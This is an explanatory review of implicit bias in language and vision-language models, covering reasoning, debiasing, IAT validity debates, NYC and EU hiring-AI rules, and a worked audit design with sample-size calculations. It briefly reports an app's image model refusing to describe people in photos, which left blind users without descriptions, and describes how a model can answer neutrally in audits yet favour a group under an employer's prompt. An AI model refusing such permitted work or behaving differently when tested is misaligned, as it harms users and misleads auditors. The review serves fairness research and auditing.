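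The earnings question isn't a perfect comparison either, because men do earn more on average, and a model could answer from statistics without recommending that anyone hire a man. The missing test would use the same hiring question for pairs of faces that differ in gender, pairs that differ in race, and pairs that differ in how competent the faces look. If the topic-by-topic view is right, the same model should be neutral or refuse when the faces differ in gender or race, and choose firmly when they differ in apparent competence.

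### Does reasoning reduce bias or strengthen it?

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them a chance to detect a stereotype. Apsel and Jones tested whether this reduces stereotyping, using the word-association task of Bai and colleagues, in which a model assigns names or groups to words. The score adds the share of stereotyped pairings in each half of the word list and subtracts 1, so it is 1 when every pairing follows the stereotype and 0 when the pairings are balanced. Each model did the task 50 times for each of 15 stereotypes.

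| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Claude's share of stereotyped pairings fell from about 79 to 59 per cent, while Gemini and Llama hardly changed. Lehr and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning models mostly preferred the competent-looking face more strongly than GPT-4o did, especially in hiring and investment decisions.

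The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Apsel and Jones | Lehr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Assign words to names or groups | Choose between two faces |
| Topics | Race, gender, religion and health | Competence, hiring and investment |
| Comparison | Reasoning on and off | Newer reasoning models and GPT-4o |
| Same model in both conditions | Claude, Gemini and Llama | None |
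| Instruction to rely on instincts when uncertain | No | Yes |

The clear evidence that reasoning reduces bias comes from one model, Claude Opus 4.1, in the first study. That study's GPT comparison doesn't isolate reasoning because it uses two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3. The face study shows that reasoning does not reliably prevent the preference, but it can't establish whether reasoning causes or strengthens it, because GPT-5 also differs from GPT-4o in its training data and probably in how well it detects small differences between faces.

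At least three explanations fit both findings. One is that reasoning may help only with topics that alignment training has covered. Apsel and Jones favour a similar explanation, because reasoning did not change the models' associations for neutral words with pleasant or unpleasant overtones, such as "restore" and "cause". But a null result on one test doesn't establish that reasoning affects only social bias, and reasoning also had no significant overall effect on five of the 15 social stereotypes, including those about skin tone and weight.

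The task may also explain the difference. A list with "salary", "office", "wedding" and "children" next to the names Ben and Julia looks like a test of stereotypes, and a model that writes out its reasoning has a good chance of recognising it. Two similar faces don't have such obvious cues, and the instruction to rely on instincts discourages the model from reconsidering its answer.

The third explanation is that the newer models may have chosen by the pictures' position less often than GPT-4o did, which would raise their scores even if their preference between the faces was no stronger. Reasoning had a similar effect in the text experiments of Won and colleagues, where it made a model much less likely to give the same letter in both orders.

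An experiment could separate these explanations by testing one vision-language model with reasoning on and off. The model would answer the same hiring question about pairs of pictures that differ in gender, race or competence-related facial structure, with and without the line about instincts. It would also be tested with word lists on the same topics. If reasoning reduced preferences based on gender and race but not facial structure, the topic would be the likely cause. If it reduced preferences in the word lists but not in the pictures, that would point to the task. Reporting how often the model chose the same position after the pictures were swapped would test the third explanation. If reasoning reduced every preference, GPT-5's high rates would have to come from other changes in the newer models.

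### Asking a model whether it could be wrong

A simpler remedy is to ask the model to reconsider its answer. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) borrowed this idea from research on human decisions, which shows that people often improve a judgment by considering why it might be mistaken. He gave ChatGPT-4o a list of 14 words to divide between Sara and John. The model assigned all seven words about home and family to Sara and all seven about work to John, which would score 1 on the scale that Apsel and Jones used. When Hills asked, "Could you be wrong?", it replied that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes and offered to revise the list.

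Hills repeated the exchange more than ten times with consistent results, and found comparable replies from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models. These replies show that the models can describe the stereotype in their own answers, but Hills did not score a revised list, so we can't tell from them whether the question removes it. A model might also admit to possible error regardless of what it had answered. To check this, a tester could ask the same question after a stereotyped list and after a balanced one, request a new list each time, and compare the scores.

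Even if the second answer were better, someone would have to ask for it. A program that ranks thousands of applicants could add the question automatically, but it would need to use the revised answer instead of the first. The task also used only text, and a model that can identify the stereotype in a list of words may not be able to report that the shape of a jaw influenced its choice.

### Changing the model

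Debiasing methods change the model itself, so they don't rely on the user. One method for CLIP adds learned embeddings to the text query and trains them so that a second network can't recover a person's gender from the results. Hamidieh and colleagues found less gender bias but more racial bias in this modified version of CLIP. The gap between men and women narrowed most for White people. The words "ambitious" and "rich", which the original model had linked most strongly with East Asian people, became more strongly linked with White people. The association of Middle Eastern men with "terrorist" also grew stronger. A test that covered only gender would have missed the increase in racial bias, though some of these changes may be due to the two models' different image encoders.

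Debiasing can also make a model less useful. Switching off the "social neurons" that An and colleagues identified largely avoided this problem in InternVL2, but removed only about half of the measured gender differences.

For high-stakes decisions, Lehr and colleagues suggest withholding the picture of the face. In hiring, this prevents facial structure from affecting the choice and loses little useful information, because a face is almost no guide to competence. But other uses depend on the picture. Be My AI, an app that uses GPT-4 to describe images to blind people, stopped answering questions about pictures of people for a time. Wolfe and colleagues attribute this to concern that the model would make inappropriate judgments about faces. The restriction prevented those judgments, but it also denied blind users descriptions of the people in their pictures.

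## Do the test scores predict how a model treats people?

When Lehr and colleagues advise withholding faces, they assume that a preference found in a test would also affect real applicants. Psychologists have argued for years over whether the same assumption holds for people who take the Implicit Association Test.

### The argument over the human test

A score can predict behaviour only if it is reasonably stable. Greenwald and Lai (2020), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, pooled earlier studies and found an internal consistency of 0.80, which means the parts of a single session agree well. But when the same people took the test on two occasions, their scores correlated at only 0.50. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who scores one standard deviation above average the first time has a 28 per cent chance of scoring below average the next time. Greenwald and Lai consider the test reliable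 enough for research that correlates scores across many people, but not for diagnosing an individual.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, estimate how well the scores predict behaviour. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues, 2009) covered 122 research reports on a wide range of topics. On average, test scores correlated with behaviour and judgments at 0.274, compared with 0.361 for questionnaires. In studies of relations between Black and White people, the test had the stronger correlation, at 0.236 compared with about 0.12 for questionnaires.

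Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, pooled the studies on race and ethnicity again and found an average correlation of 0.148. They concluded that the test predicted every kind of outcome except brain activity poorly, and no better than simple questionnaires did. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015), in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test*, replied that most of the gap between this estimate and the earlier one came from different rules about which results to include, and that small effects can still matter to society. Oswald and colleagues (2015), in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, answered that the scores explain only a small fraction of discrimination in every analysis.

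Both sides can cite the correlation of 0.148. It means that the scores account for about 2 per cent of the variation in behaviour (0.148 squared). But if half of all employers score high on the test and half discriminate, it also means that 57 per cent of the high scorers discriminate, compared with 43 per cent of the low scorers. That difference is little help in judging one employer, but across thousands of applications many people could miss out on a job because of it.

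*Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018), the largest of these reviews, suggests that the link between test scores and behaviour varies widely between studies. It covers 217 reports with 36,071 participants. The test and the questionnaires each slightly improved the prediction of behaviour when the other was taken into account (standardised coefficients of 0.14 and 0.11). Correlations between the test and behaviour in individual studies could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.14 to 0.32. They averaged 0.37 in 13 studies that set out to examine the link, used the standard test with clearly opposed attributes, compared the treatment of two groups and measured behaviour that closely matched the test. The average was 0.02 in six studies that did poorly on these points. Both averages come from few studies, and combining features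 already found to matter tends to widen the gap. Still, it is unsurprising that a close match between test and behaviour matters, since one report related racial attitudes to tobacco use.

People with a stake in the answer wrote much of this literature. Greenwald introduced the test and co-wrote the 2009 and 2018 reviews with Banaji. Oswald, Mitchell and Tetlock, three of the critics, consulted for a company that offers services on the legal uses of prejudice research. In *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, Schimmack (2021) goes further than these critics and disputes that the test measures hidden attitudes.

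Greenwald and Lai also describe a different defence. Payne and colleagues argued in 2017 that "most of the systematic variance in implicit bias is situational", so scores reflect places and settings more than individuals. Their main evidence is that the average scores of White residents of each American state hardly changed over ten years, although individual scores fluctuate. But averages over many people would be stable whether bias came mainly from situations or from individuals, because individual fluctuations cancel out. Other psychologists replied that Payne and colleagues underrated the evidence of lasting differences between people.

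Unstable scores are less of a problem with models, because a tester can repeat a question thousands of times and average the answers. The point about situations is more relevant, because a prompt is part of a model's situation, and changing one line of the prompt removed the models' preference for their own names.

### Word associations and decisions in text models

In the human studies, researchers ask whether people with higher scores discriminate more. With models, they first have to choose whether to compare different models, different stereotypes or repeated answers from one model. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of their 2024 paper, mainly compares repeated answers from one model.

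They gave two tests to eight text models, all since superseded, using 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The first was the word-association task that Apsel and Jones later used, scored from 0 (balanced) to 1 (fully stereotyped). In the second, the model made a decision about people it had just invented. For example, it wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple, then said which should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. A decision scored 1 if it went against the marginalised group and 0 if it did not, so a model without bias would average 0.5.

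On a standard benchmark of questions without enough information to answer, GPT-4 had correctly responded that they were unanswerable 98 per cent of the time. Yet across the eight models, each of the new tests found significant bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though the exceptions differed between the tests. The word test found no bias about Asian or Hispanic names, but in the decision test GPT-4 tended to recommend applicants with such names for lower-status jobs.

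To measure the link between the tests, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt and fitted a logistic regression, which relates a score to the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. The coefficient was 0.986, so each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by e^0.986, or 2.68 (with a margin of error from about 2.1 to 3.4). If a balanced word list goes with an even chance of a biased decision, a completely stereotyped list goes with a 73 per cent chance. The relationship is clear, but more than a quarter of the decisions in that case would not be biased.

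Putting both tasks in one prompt may have strengthened the link. After pairing "management" with Ben, GPT-4 might assign Ben the management workshop because that matches its earlier answer. Running the tasks in separate conversations and comparing average scores for each stereotype would remove this effect.

The decision test is also nearly the same as the word test. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity may limit how well the decision test represents real decisions. As in the human studies, a close match between tests makes prediction easier but less informative about other behaviour. When GPT-4 judged one person at a time instead of comparing two, its bias shrank. It said yes 91 per cent of the time when asked whether a female student should study science, and 100 per cent for the humanities. A score that predicts how a model compares people may therefore be little help in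 predicting how it assesses applicants one at a time.

The two tests agreed only loosely across the eight models. Alpaca and the smallest Llama 2 model showed relatively little bias on both. But larger models tended to have stronger word associations without tending to make more biased decisions.

### From an encoder's associations to its search results

For models that process images, the closest evidence concerns contrastive encoders and similar models. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) tested BLIP-2 and two sizes of CLIP. The researchers blended faces within groups from 597 photographs to make 1,000 pictures for each of six combinations of race and gender.

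For each picture, Ghate and colleagues used a version of the embedding association test to calculate how much closer its embedding lay to 25 very positive words than to 25 very negative ones. The encoder then retrieved the 500 best matches for that picture from about 20,000 sentences, such as "This is the word happy." They averaged people's ratings of how pleasant the retrieved words were, then calculated the rank correlation between the association scores and these averages across the 1,000 pictures of a group.

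In this experiment the correlation averaged 0.81. Other experiments used text to search for pictures, or measured links to a group instead of pleasantness. The average over all 114 analyses was 0.83, but 42 of them were checks of the method, such as whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. Without these, the four experiments on social bias average 0.82.

Much of this agreement is built in, because the encoder ranks sentences by the same cosine similarity used to compute the association score. The score is therefore roughly a small sample of the ranking it predicts. Ghate and colleagues argue that the link still isn't trivial, because it varies between groups. When BLIP-2 searched for pictures using phrases about a group, the correlation was 0.86 for White women but 0.51 for Asian men.

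The correlations also don't show which group fares worse, only that, among pictures of Black women, those with more negative associations retrieve more negative words. The average association scores, which can be compared across groups, were lowest for Black women (−1.43 on a standardised scale) and highest for Asian women (1.21), with White men and women both near 0.45.

These results apply directly to an image search that uses an encoder without further training, because retrieval is the task the search performs. They are weaker evidence about systems that developers train further. Ghate and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cabello and colleagues, which found that bias in such encoders' internal representations did not consistently correlate with bias after training for a specific task. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit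 biases in LLMs*, find the same inconsistency in text models. They see this as a reason to measure associations through a model's replies instead of its embeddings.

### A test on which GPT-5 shows almost no bias

Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, found large differences between three text models, although one might expect every large model to show the associations if they came simply from human language. Their version of the Implicit Association Test shows the model one word and two pairings, such as "Male + Career" and "Female + Family". The correct answer is the pairing that contains the word's category, so a word about careers belongs with "Career" whichever gender it is paired with. Half of the trials reverse the pairings, so "Career" goes with "Female". Associative interference is the drop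 in correct answers when the pairings go against the stereotype.

The framework has two stages because a refusal or a badly formatted reply could look like a wrong answer. Cohen and Kincaid first estimate how often a model gives a valid answer, and then measure interference among the valid answers only. All three models gave valid answers over 98 per cent of the time, so refusals can't explain the results. The table gives the drop in correct answers in percentage points, with the 95 per cent interval in brackets:

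| Model | Gender and career | Gender and science |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.6 (2.6 to 17.3) | 2.0 (0.3 to 5.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.7 (0.2 to 4.9) | 0.2 (−0.2 to 1.1) |
| GPT-5 | 0.4 (−0.3 to 1.7) | 0.1 (−0.3 to 0.7) |

Each condition had 80 trials, so Claude's 8.6 points amount to about seven extra errors. The task is also easy, and a model that follows the rule almost perfectly will show little interference, whatever associations it has learned. This may explain GPT-5's result. Cohen and Kincaid say that a result near zero does not prove fairness.

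Other experiments with GPT-5 support that caution. GPT-5 usually picked the man as the higher earner in Chen and colleagues' pairs of edited photographs, and it nearly always picked the more competent-looking face in Lehr and colleagues' hiring and investment questions. Its interference scores alone would have been a poor guide to these choices, though the tasks differ in too many ways to show why.

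### Word statistics or unfair treatment?

Critics can accept all these results and still reject the conclusion that the models would discriminate. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman makes this argument about Bai and colleagues' preprint in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (2024). Models learn word statistics, including stereotypes, from human text, and alignment training mainly changes answers to prompts like those it covered, so nobody should be surprised if some prompts bring the stereotypes out. There is no agreed way to sample prompts, so a researcher can easily find some that produce a large effect. Some associations, such as a link between women and yoga, are also accurate, and a useful model should keep them.

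Another possible explanation is that the model is just complying with the test. A model told to write Julia or Ben after every word cannot answer "neither", and a stereotyped list may only show that the model recognised the pattern it seemed to be asked for. Cohen and Kincaid's method separates refusals from wrong answers, but it does not show whether a valid answer reflects a preference or an attempt to give the tester the expected answer.

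The word "implicit" can also mislead readers by suggesting a mind with hidden attitudes. Abramski and colleagues introduce implicit bias in models by comparing it to people's subconscious associations, and Lin and Li write that models increasingly show humanlike cognitive traits. A reader who pictures a prejudiced person will expect the prejudice to turn up in many situations. The tests have not yet shown that models' preferences are this consistent, and in experiments so far the preferences often change with the task and the wording.

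Greenwald and Lai define "implicit" as "indirectly measured", even for people, so the term doesn't have to mean "unconscious". They also cite experiments in which people predicted their own test scores with some accuracy, which would be strange if the associations were wholly unconscious. Bai and colleagues use the word in the same limited sense and state that their method does not assess whether a model is conscious. Cohen and Kincaid say that models have no attitudes or beliefs, but still consider the interference worth measuring.

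This last point matters most to defenders, because someone who loses a job over a model's choice is no better off if the cause was word statistics rather than an attitude. A choice that stays the same when the tester changes the order and wording matters regardless of its cause. The argument about small effects is also stronger for models than for people. Human recruiters have different biases, which may partly cancel out across a labour market, but a single model used by many employers would repeat the same bias. Bai and colleagues add that nobody can list every decision a general-purpose model will face, so an association test that is easy to run is useful as an early warning.

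This defence is more convincing for forced choices than for word associations. A model that chooses whom to hire is making the relevant kind of decision, though we don't know whether it would choose the same way when given a CV and a job description. Predicting decisions from word associations requires the further assumption that the associations carry over into decisions. The best evidence for that assumption comes from one old text model doing two very similar tasks in the same prompt.

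### What evidence would settle it?

Researchers could measure a model's association scores, publish a prediction of which groups it will disadvantage, and only then examine its decisions in a task people use it for. The pictures would have to be new, and the decisions would have to be compared with an independent standard, such as ratings of the applicants' qualifications by people who had not seen the photographs. If the predictions failed repeatedly, the critics would be right that the scores are of little use for predicting how a model treats people. Accurate predictions would favour the defenders, even if word statistics explained every score.

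Researchers comparing models would need about 55 independent ones to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.37, the average in the best-matched human studies, and about 356 for a correlation of 0.148. Models from the same company share data and methods, so they aren't fully independent. It would be more practical to take one model and check whether the stereotypes with the highest scores also produce the largest gaps in its decisions.

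The scores would also have to add to what simpler methods can predict, as Kurdi and colleagues required of the human test. A direct question might predict the outcome equally well, and a small trial of the real task would probably predict it better. Association tests would then be useful mainly when the task isn't yet known. Even then, they start from known stereotypes, so they can miss new biases. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can form such biases as they explore a task.

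A text-only study, *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to a deployed task because it examines content moderation, for which companies already use language models. The researchers collected harmless comments that models had wrongly flagged as toxic, then asked the same models to imagine who might have written each comment and in what situation. The imagined scenes involved topics such as politics and conspiracy theories more often than scenes imagined for correctly judged comments. Adding a topic cue before a comment also changed how often the models flagged harmless comments, which is evidence that topics influence the decision. Because the researchers started from errors the models had already made, their study helps explain those errors but doesn't show that association scores can predict new ones.

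None of the image experiments described above used test scores to predict how a model treats people in a deployed task, though such a study may exist. Lehr and colleagues asked hiring questions without providing CVs, and Ghate and colleagues predicted retrieval from the same similarities that produce it. Chen and colleagues' salary task, which included a short biography, is closer to a real decision. A reasonable first test would be to measure the same models' associations, then use them to predict the salary gaps for a new set of portraits.

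## How should a fairness audit test for hidden preferences?

An auditor who can run a hiring tool can look at its past decisions, or give it test applicants, and count whom it selects. Fairness audits usually compare these counts between legally protected groups, such as men and women or people of different races. An auditor who has these counts doesn't need an association score to predict how the tool will treat people.

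### Impact ratios and the four-fifths rule

The standard measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. Suppose a tool chooses whom to invite to an interview:

| Group | Applicants | Invited | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 69 | 23% | 0.77 |

American federal guidelines from 1978 introduced the four-fifths rule of thumb, which treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of a disadvantage. The women's ratio of 0.77 is below 0.80. Three more invitations to women would raise their selection rate to 24 per cent and the ratio to exactly 0.80, which passes.

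The ratio does not account for the number of applicants. If a tool invites three of ten men and two of ten women, the ratio is 0.67, although the groups differ by only one invitation. If it invites 3,000 of 10,000 men and 2,500 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.83 and the tool passes, although a gap of 500 invitations is very unlikely to be due to chance. An audit should therefore give a margin of error with the ratio.

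Some audits compare error rates instead, such as the share of qualified applicants the tool rejects. Suppose 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are qualified, and the tool invites 30 of each, so the impact ratio is 1. If 28 of the invited men but only 20 of the invited women are qualified, the tool has rejected 30 per cent of the qualified men and 50 per cent of the qualified women. This comparison needs an independent judgment of who is qualified, which employers rarely have for people they didn't hire.

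### How a preference can survive an audit

A model that answers neutrally in an audit may still favour one group when an employer's prompt forces it to choose. Suppose an auditor shows a model 100 pairs of equally qualified applicants, each with one applicant from group A and one from group B. The model can answer "no difference", in which case both advance. It does so for 95 pairs, picks the A applicant in four and picks the B applicant in one. The selection rates are 99 and 96 per cent, giving an impact ratio of 0.97, which is close to parity. If the employer's prompt requires one name per pair and the model keeps favouring A four to one, it selects 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B, and the ratio falls to 0.25.

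An audit can also overstate a preference. Lehr and colleagues told their models to rely on instinct when uncertain, and they call for tests without that instruction. An employer's prompt that asks for evidence from a CV might produce a much weaker preference for competent-looking faces than they found. Auditors can find out only by testing the deployed prompt.

A tool can also favour a trait that the audit doesn't record. In this invented example, half of the men and half of the women have faces that people would call competent-looking:

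| | More competent-looking | Less competent-looking | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men invited | 80 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 120 of 400 |
| Women invited | 80 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 120 of 400 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 20% | 30% |

The impact ratio is 1 for gender and 0.50 for face shape, but nobody calculates the second ratio because application forms don't record face shape.

If the trait is more common in one group, the usual figures will show part of the preference, but possibly too little for the tool to fail the audit. People tend to see more masculine faces as more competent. Suppose 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women have competent-looking faces, and the tool invites people at the same rates as before. It selects 32 per cent of men and 28 per cent of women. The ratio is 0.88, so the tool passes, even though its preference for competent-looking faces now also disadvantages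 women.

Lehr and colleagues recommend adding tests of facial structure to developers' existing audits. An audit would still cover only the traits that someone thought to include, and they point out that models could have preferences in so many areas that addressing each one separately may be impossible.

### Direction and representativeness

An audit can miss a stereotype about a group even when it records that group. *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024) distinguishes two properties of a stereotype. Direction is where a group falls on a trait, such as whether a model describes its members as competent or incompetent. Representativeness is how much of the description concerns that trait, in either direction.

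Suppose a hiring tool writes summaries of applicants. For every ten trait words about men, eight concern competence ("skilled", "sharp") and two concern warmth ("friendly"). For women, the numbers are reversed. If all the words are favourable, an audit of direction, which checks only whether words are favourable or unfavourable, finds no difference. A recruiter who reads the summaries would still learn much less about the women's abilities than the men's.

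Nicolas and Caliskan tested two text-only models that are now old. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for characteristics that people associate with various groups, and they also tested SBERT, which produces sentence embeddings. In GPT-3.5's answers, engineers and musicians had nearly the same direction score for competence, but competence was more representative of engineers, meaning that it made up more of their description. Across all groups, direction explained only 3 to 6 per cent of the variation in representativeness.

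Some of that independence could be noise, because two imprecise scores will correlate weakly even if the underlying properties are closely related. The overlap was also larger for surnames, which are closer to the input a hiring tool receives. For surnames, direction explained 37 per cent of the variation in warmth and 27 per cent in competence in GPT-3.5's answers. Even so, both models gave Hispanic and White surnames similar direction scores for competence while associating White surnames with competence words more often. Counting the topics of a tool's summaries as well as measuring their tone takes an auditor little extra work, and the same count would work for descriptions of pictures.

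### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to make or substantially assist hiring and promotion decisions. The city enacted it on 11 December 2021 (AGORA, *NYC Local Law 144*) and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023 (Maurer, 2023, *NYC Clarifies Who and What Is Covered Under AI Bias Law*). Employers must obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates, or face civil penalties that can accrue daily (Washington Legal Foundation, August 2026).

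Under the law, auditors calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, but the law sets no minimum ratio. The audits do not cover attractiveness or face shape, and the law does not require an indirect test. The city's rules generally call for data from the tool's actual use, which would reflect the deployed prompt, but they allow test data when there is too little data from actual use. Auditors are therefore most likely to miss a preference that appears only under the employer's prompt when they rely on test data.

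Under the rules, audits of tools that give scores compare the share of each group that scores above the median, which can understate the gap between groups on a short list. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, men score 3 points higher on average, and the scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. About 54 per cent of men and 46 per cent of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, it invites 11.7 per cent of men and 8.3 per cent of women, a ratio of about 0.7.

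In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). State auditors found 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city's consumer and worker protection agency had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The Comptroller's office also faulted the agency's reviews of the bias audits. The agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

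### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act treats hiring tools as high-risk. The examples in the European Commission's *Employment* include systems that rank candidates or score their spoken answers, even when recruiters can override the result. A tool that ranks applicants from video would almost certainly be high-risk too.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for such tools to 2 December 2027. A tool already on the market by then falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although tools meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Whether the rules cover a product built on a commercial model may depend on whether replacing the model counts as a significant change.

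Once the duties apply, the provider, usually the company that develops the tool, must examine its training, validation and testing data for certain biases and take measures against them. The European Commission's *Article 10* covers biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. It doesn't prescribe a test, so a provider could examine its data without running an indirect test. Technical standards could add detail, but their preparation is behind schedule, which was one reason the duties were postponed.

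Article 10 doesn't mention attractiveness. Recital 57, the Act's introductory text on employment, gives examples of those at risk: women, certain age groups, disabled people, and people of certain ethnic origins or sexual orientations. Since these are only examples and "fundamental rights" is a broad term, a lawyer could argue that a strong preference for attractive applicants falls within the duty. A provider could reply that EU discrimination law doesn't list attractiveness as a protected characteristic.

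The Act's limits on biometric categorisation (sorting people by physical or behavioural features) do not fill this gap. The Act bans systems that use such features to infer a person's race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban depends on what a system is meant to infer. A model that favours White applicants without labelling anyone's race would therefore probably fall outside it, even if the resulting discrimination were unlawful. Permitted systems that infer characteristics specially protected under EU data protection law count as high-risk. The examples in the European Commission's *Biometrics* exclude age and gender from that category and do not mention attractiveness.

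Another ban matters more for tools that use video. Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 5*). Noting that an applicant is smiling isn't emotion recognition, according to the European Commission's examples, but scoring how enthusiastic the applicant's face looks probably is.

The rules allow careful audits. The ban on biometric categorisation exempts labelling lawfully acquired data sets, so an auditor can sort test photographs by perceived ethnicity to check for bias. The 2026 regulation also lets providers and employers process sensitive personal data to detect bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. It states that this permission does not oblige employers to look for bias.

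### An audit of a tool that ranks video stills

Suppose an auditor is checking for hidden preferences in a tool that a company uses to rank applicants for a sales job. The tool sends a vision-language model one still from each applicant's recorded interview and a transcript of their answers, and the model returns a score from 0 to 100. A recruiter then interviews the top tenth.

1. The auditor copies the deployed system exactly, including the prompt, the model version, the temperature, the image size and the format of the transcript.
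2. The auditor lists the features to test. Besides gender, race and age, these should include attractiveness, face shape, lighting and camera quality.
3. Volunteers record short interviews and consent to the use of their pictures. The auditor takes one still from each and makes a counterfactual pair by editing one feature. Other people check that the edit changed this feature and little else.
4. Each version goes to the model in a separate prompt with the same transcript. If the tool compares applicants side by side, the auditor shows every pair in both orders and reports how often the model picks the same position twice.
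5. The auditor runs every prompt several times and averages the scores for each picture.
6. The auditor records refusals separately for each group, together with what the tool does next.
7. The auditor measures two other changes for comparison, using a second still from the same video and a better transcript.
8. The auditor repeats the test whenever the vendor changes the model, the prompt or the image processing.

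An audit should not count refusals as neutral, because their effect depends on the software around the model. If the software puts applicants without a score at the bottom of the list, a refusal has the same effect as a rejection. If it sends them to a human reviewer instead, a refusal might even help them.

The second still shows how much scores vary for irrelevant reasons, such as a blink in one frame or a smile in another. If two unedited stills of the same person often differ by 8 points, the tool is unreliable for individuals even if it favours no group. The better transcript lets the audit compare the effect of a face with the effect of a better answer. If a more competent-looking face adds 3 points and replacing a mediocre answer with a good one adds 12, the face has a quarter of the effect of the better answer. Even a 3-point gap can matter, since in the earlier example a gap of that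 size between men and women produced an impact ratio of about 0.7 for the top tenth.

A model's preference can change greatly after an update. An employer who had tested GPT-4o's hiring choices on only the most similar pairs of faces would have found no preference, and upgrading to GPT-5 would then have introduced a strong one. A model's name may not show that it has changed. Lehr and colleagues used "chatgpt-4o-latest", a name that OpenAI reassigned as it updated the model. An auditor should use a fixed version where the developer offers one, and regularly rerun a small part of the test where it doesn't.

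### How many comparisons are enough?

Suppose the tool picks one of two applicants, and the auditor wants to detect a preference of 55 to 45. If the tool really had those selection rates, the impact ratio would be 45/55, or 0.82, so it would pass the four-fifths rule. The number of independent comparisons needed is

n = [ z₁ √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) ]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the share expected without a preference (0.50), and p₁ is the share the auditor wants to detect (0.55). The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, which raises a false alarm in one of 20 audits of a neutral tool. The value of z₂ is 0.84, which gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real 55:45 preference. The formula becomes

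n = (1.96 × 0.500 + 0.84 × 0.497)² / 0.05² ≈ 780

The number falls quickly for stronger preferences:

| Split to detect | Independent comparisons |
|---|---|
| 52:48 | about 4,900 |
| 55:45 | about 780 |
| 60:40 | about 194 |
| 70:30 | about 47 |

Repeated runs of one pair are not independent, so 780 runs are not enough. With 20 runs per pair and a correlation of 0.5 between runs, the design effect is 10.5, and the auditor would need about 8,200 runs on 410 pairs. With two runs per pair, one in each order, the design effect is 1.5, and the auditor would need about 1,170 runs on 585 pairs. Adding people is therefore much more efficient than adding runs per pair.

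At the same correlation, 30 pairs can never give more information than 60 independent comparisons, however often the auditor repeats them. Sixty independent comparisons are enough to detect a split of roughly 68:32. The 30 pairs that Lehr and colleagues used for each trait were therefore adequate for detecting the very large preferences they found, but they could easily have missed a 55:45 preference.

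Testing many features raises the risk of false alarms. An auditor who runs ten independent tests at the 5 per cent level has a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, even if the tool has no preferences. Lowering the level for each test to 0.5 per cent solves this but raises the number of comparisons needed to detect a 55:45 split to about 1,330.

An auditor needs fewer people when testing scores than when testing choices, because scores show how far the tool's judgment moved. If the edit shifts scores by δ on average, with a standard deviation of σ across people, the auditor needs about 7.85 × σ²/δ² people. To detect an average shift of 2 points when σ is 10, an auditor needs about 196 people.

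A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the tool is neutral. If the tool favours one version in 51 per cent of 780 independent comparisons, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 47.5 to 54.5 per cent. The auditor can say that any preference is probably weaker than 55 to 45. With 100 comparisons, the same 51 per cent would be compatible with a preference of 60 to 40.

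### What an auditor can't get

An auditor can run all these tests without the model's parameters, which the makers of the leading commercial models don't release. Measuring the model's internal representations does require them. Going without those measurements is a modest loss for a hiring audit, because applicants are affected by the model's scores, not its representations. But internal measurements could help explain a preference or suggest which features to test next.

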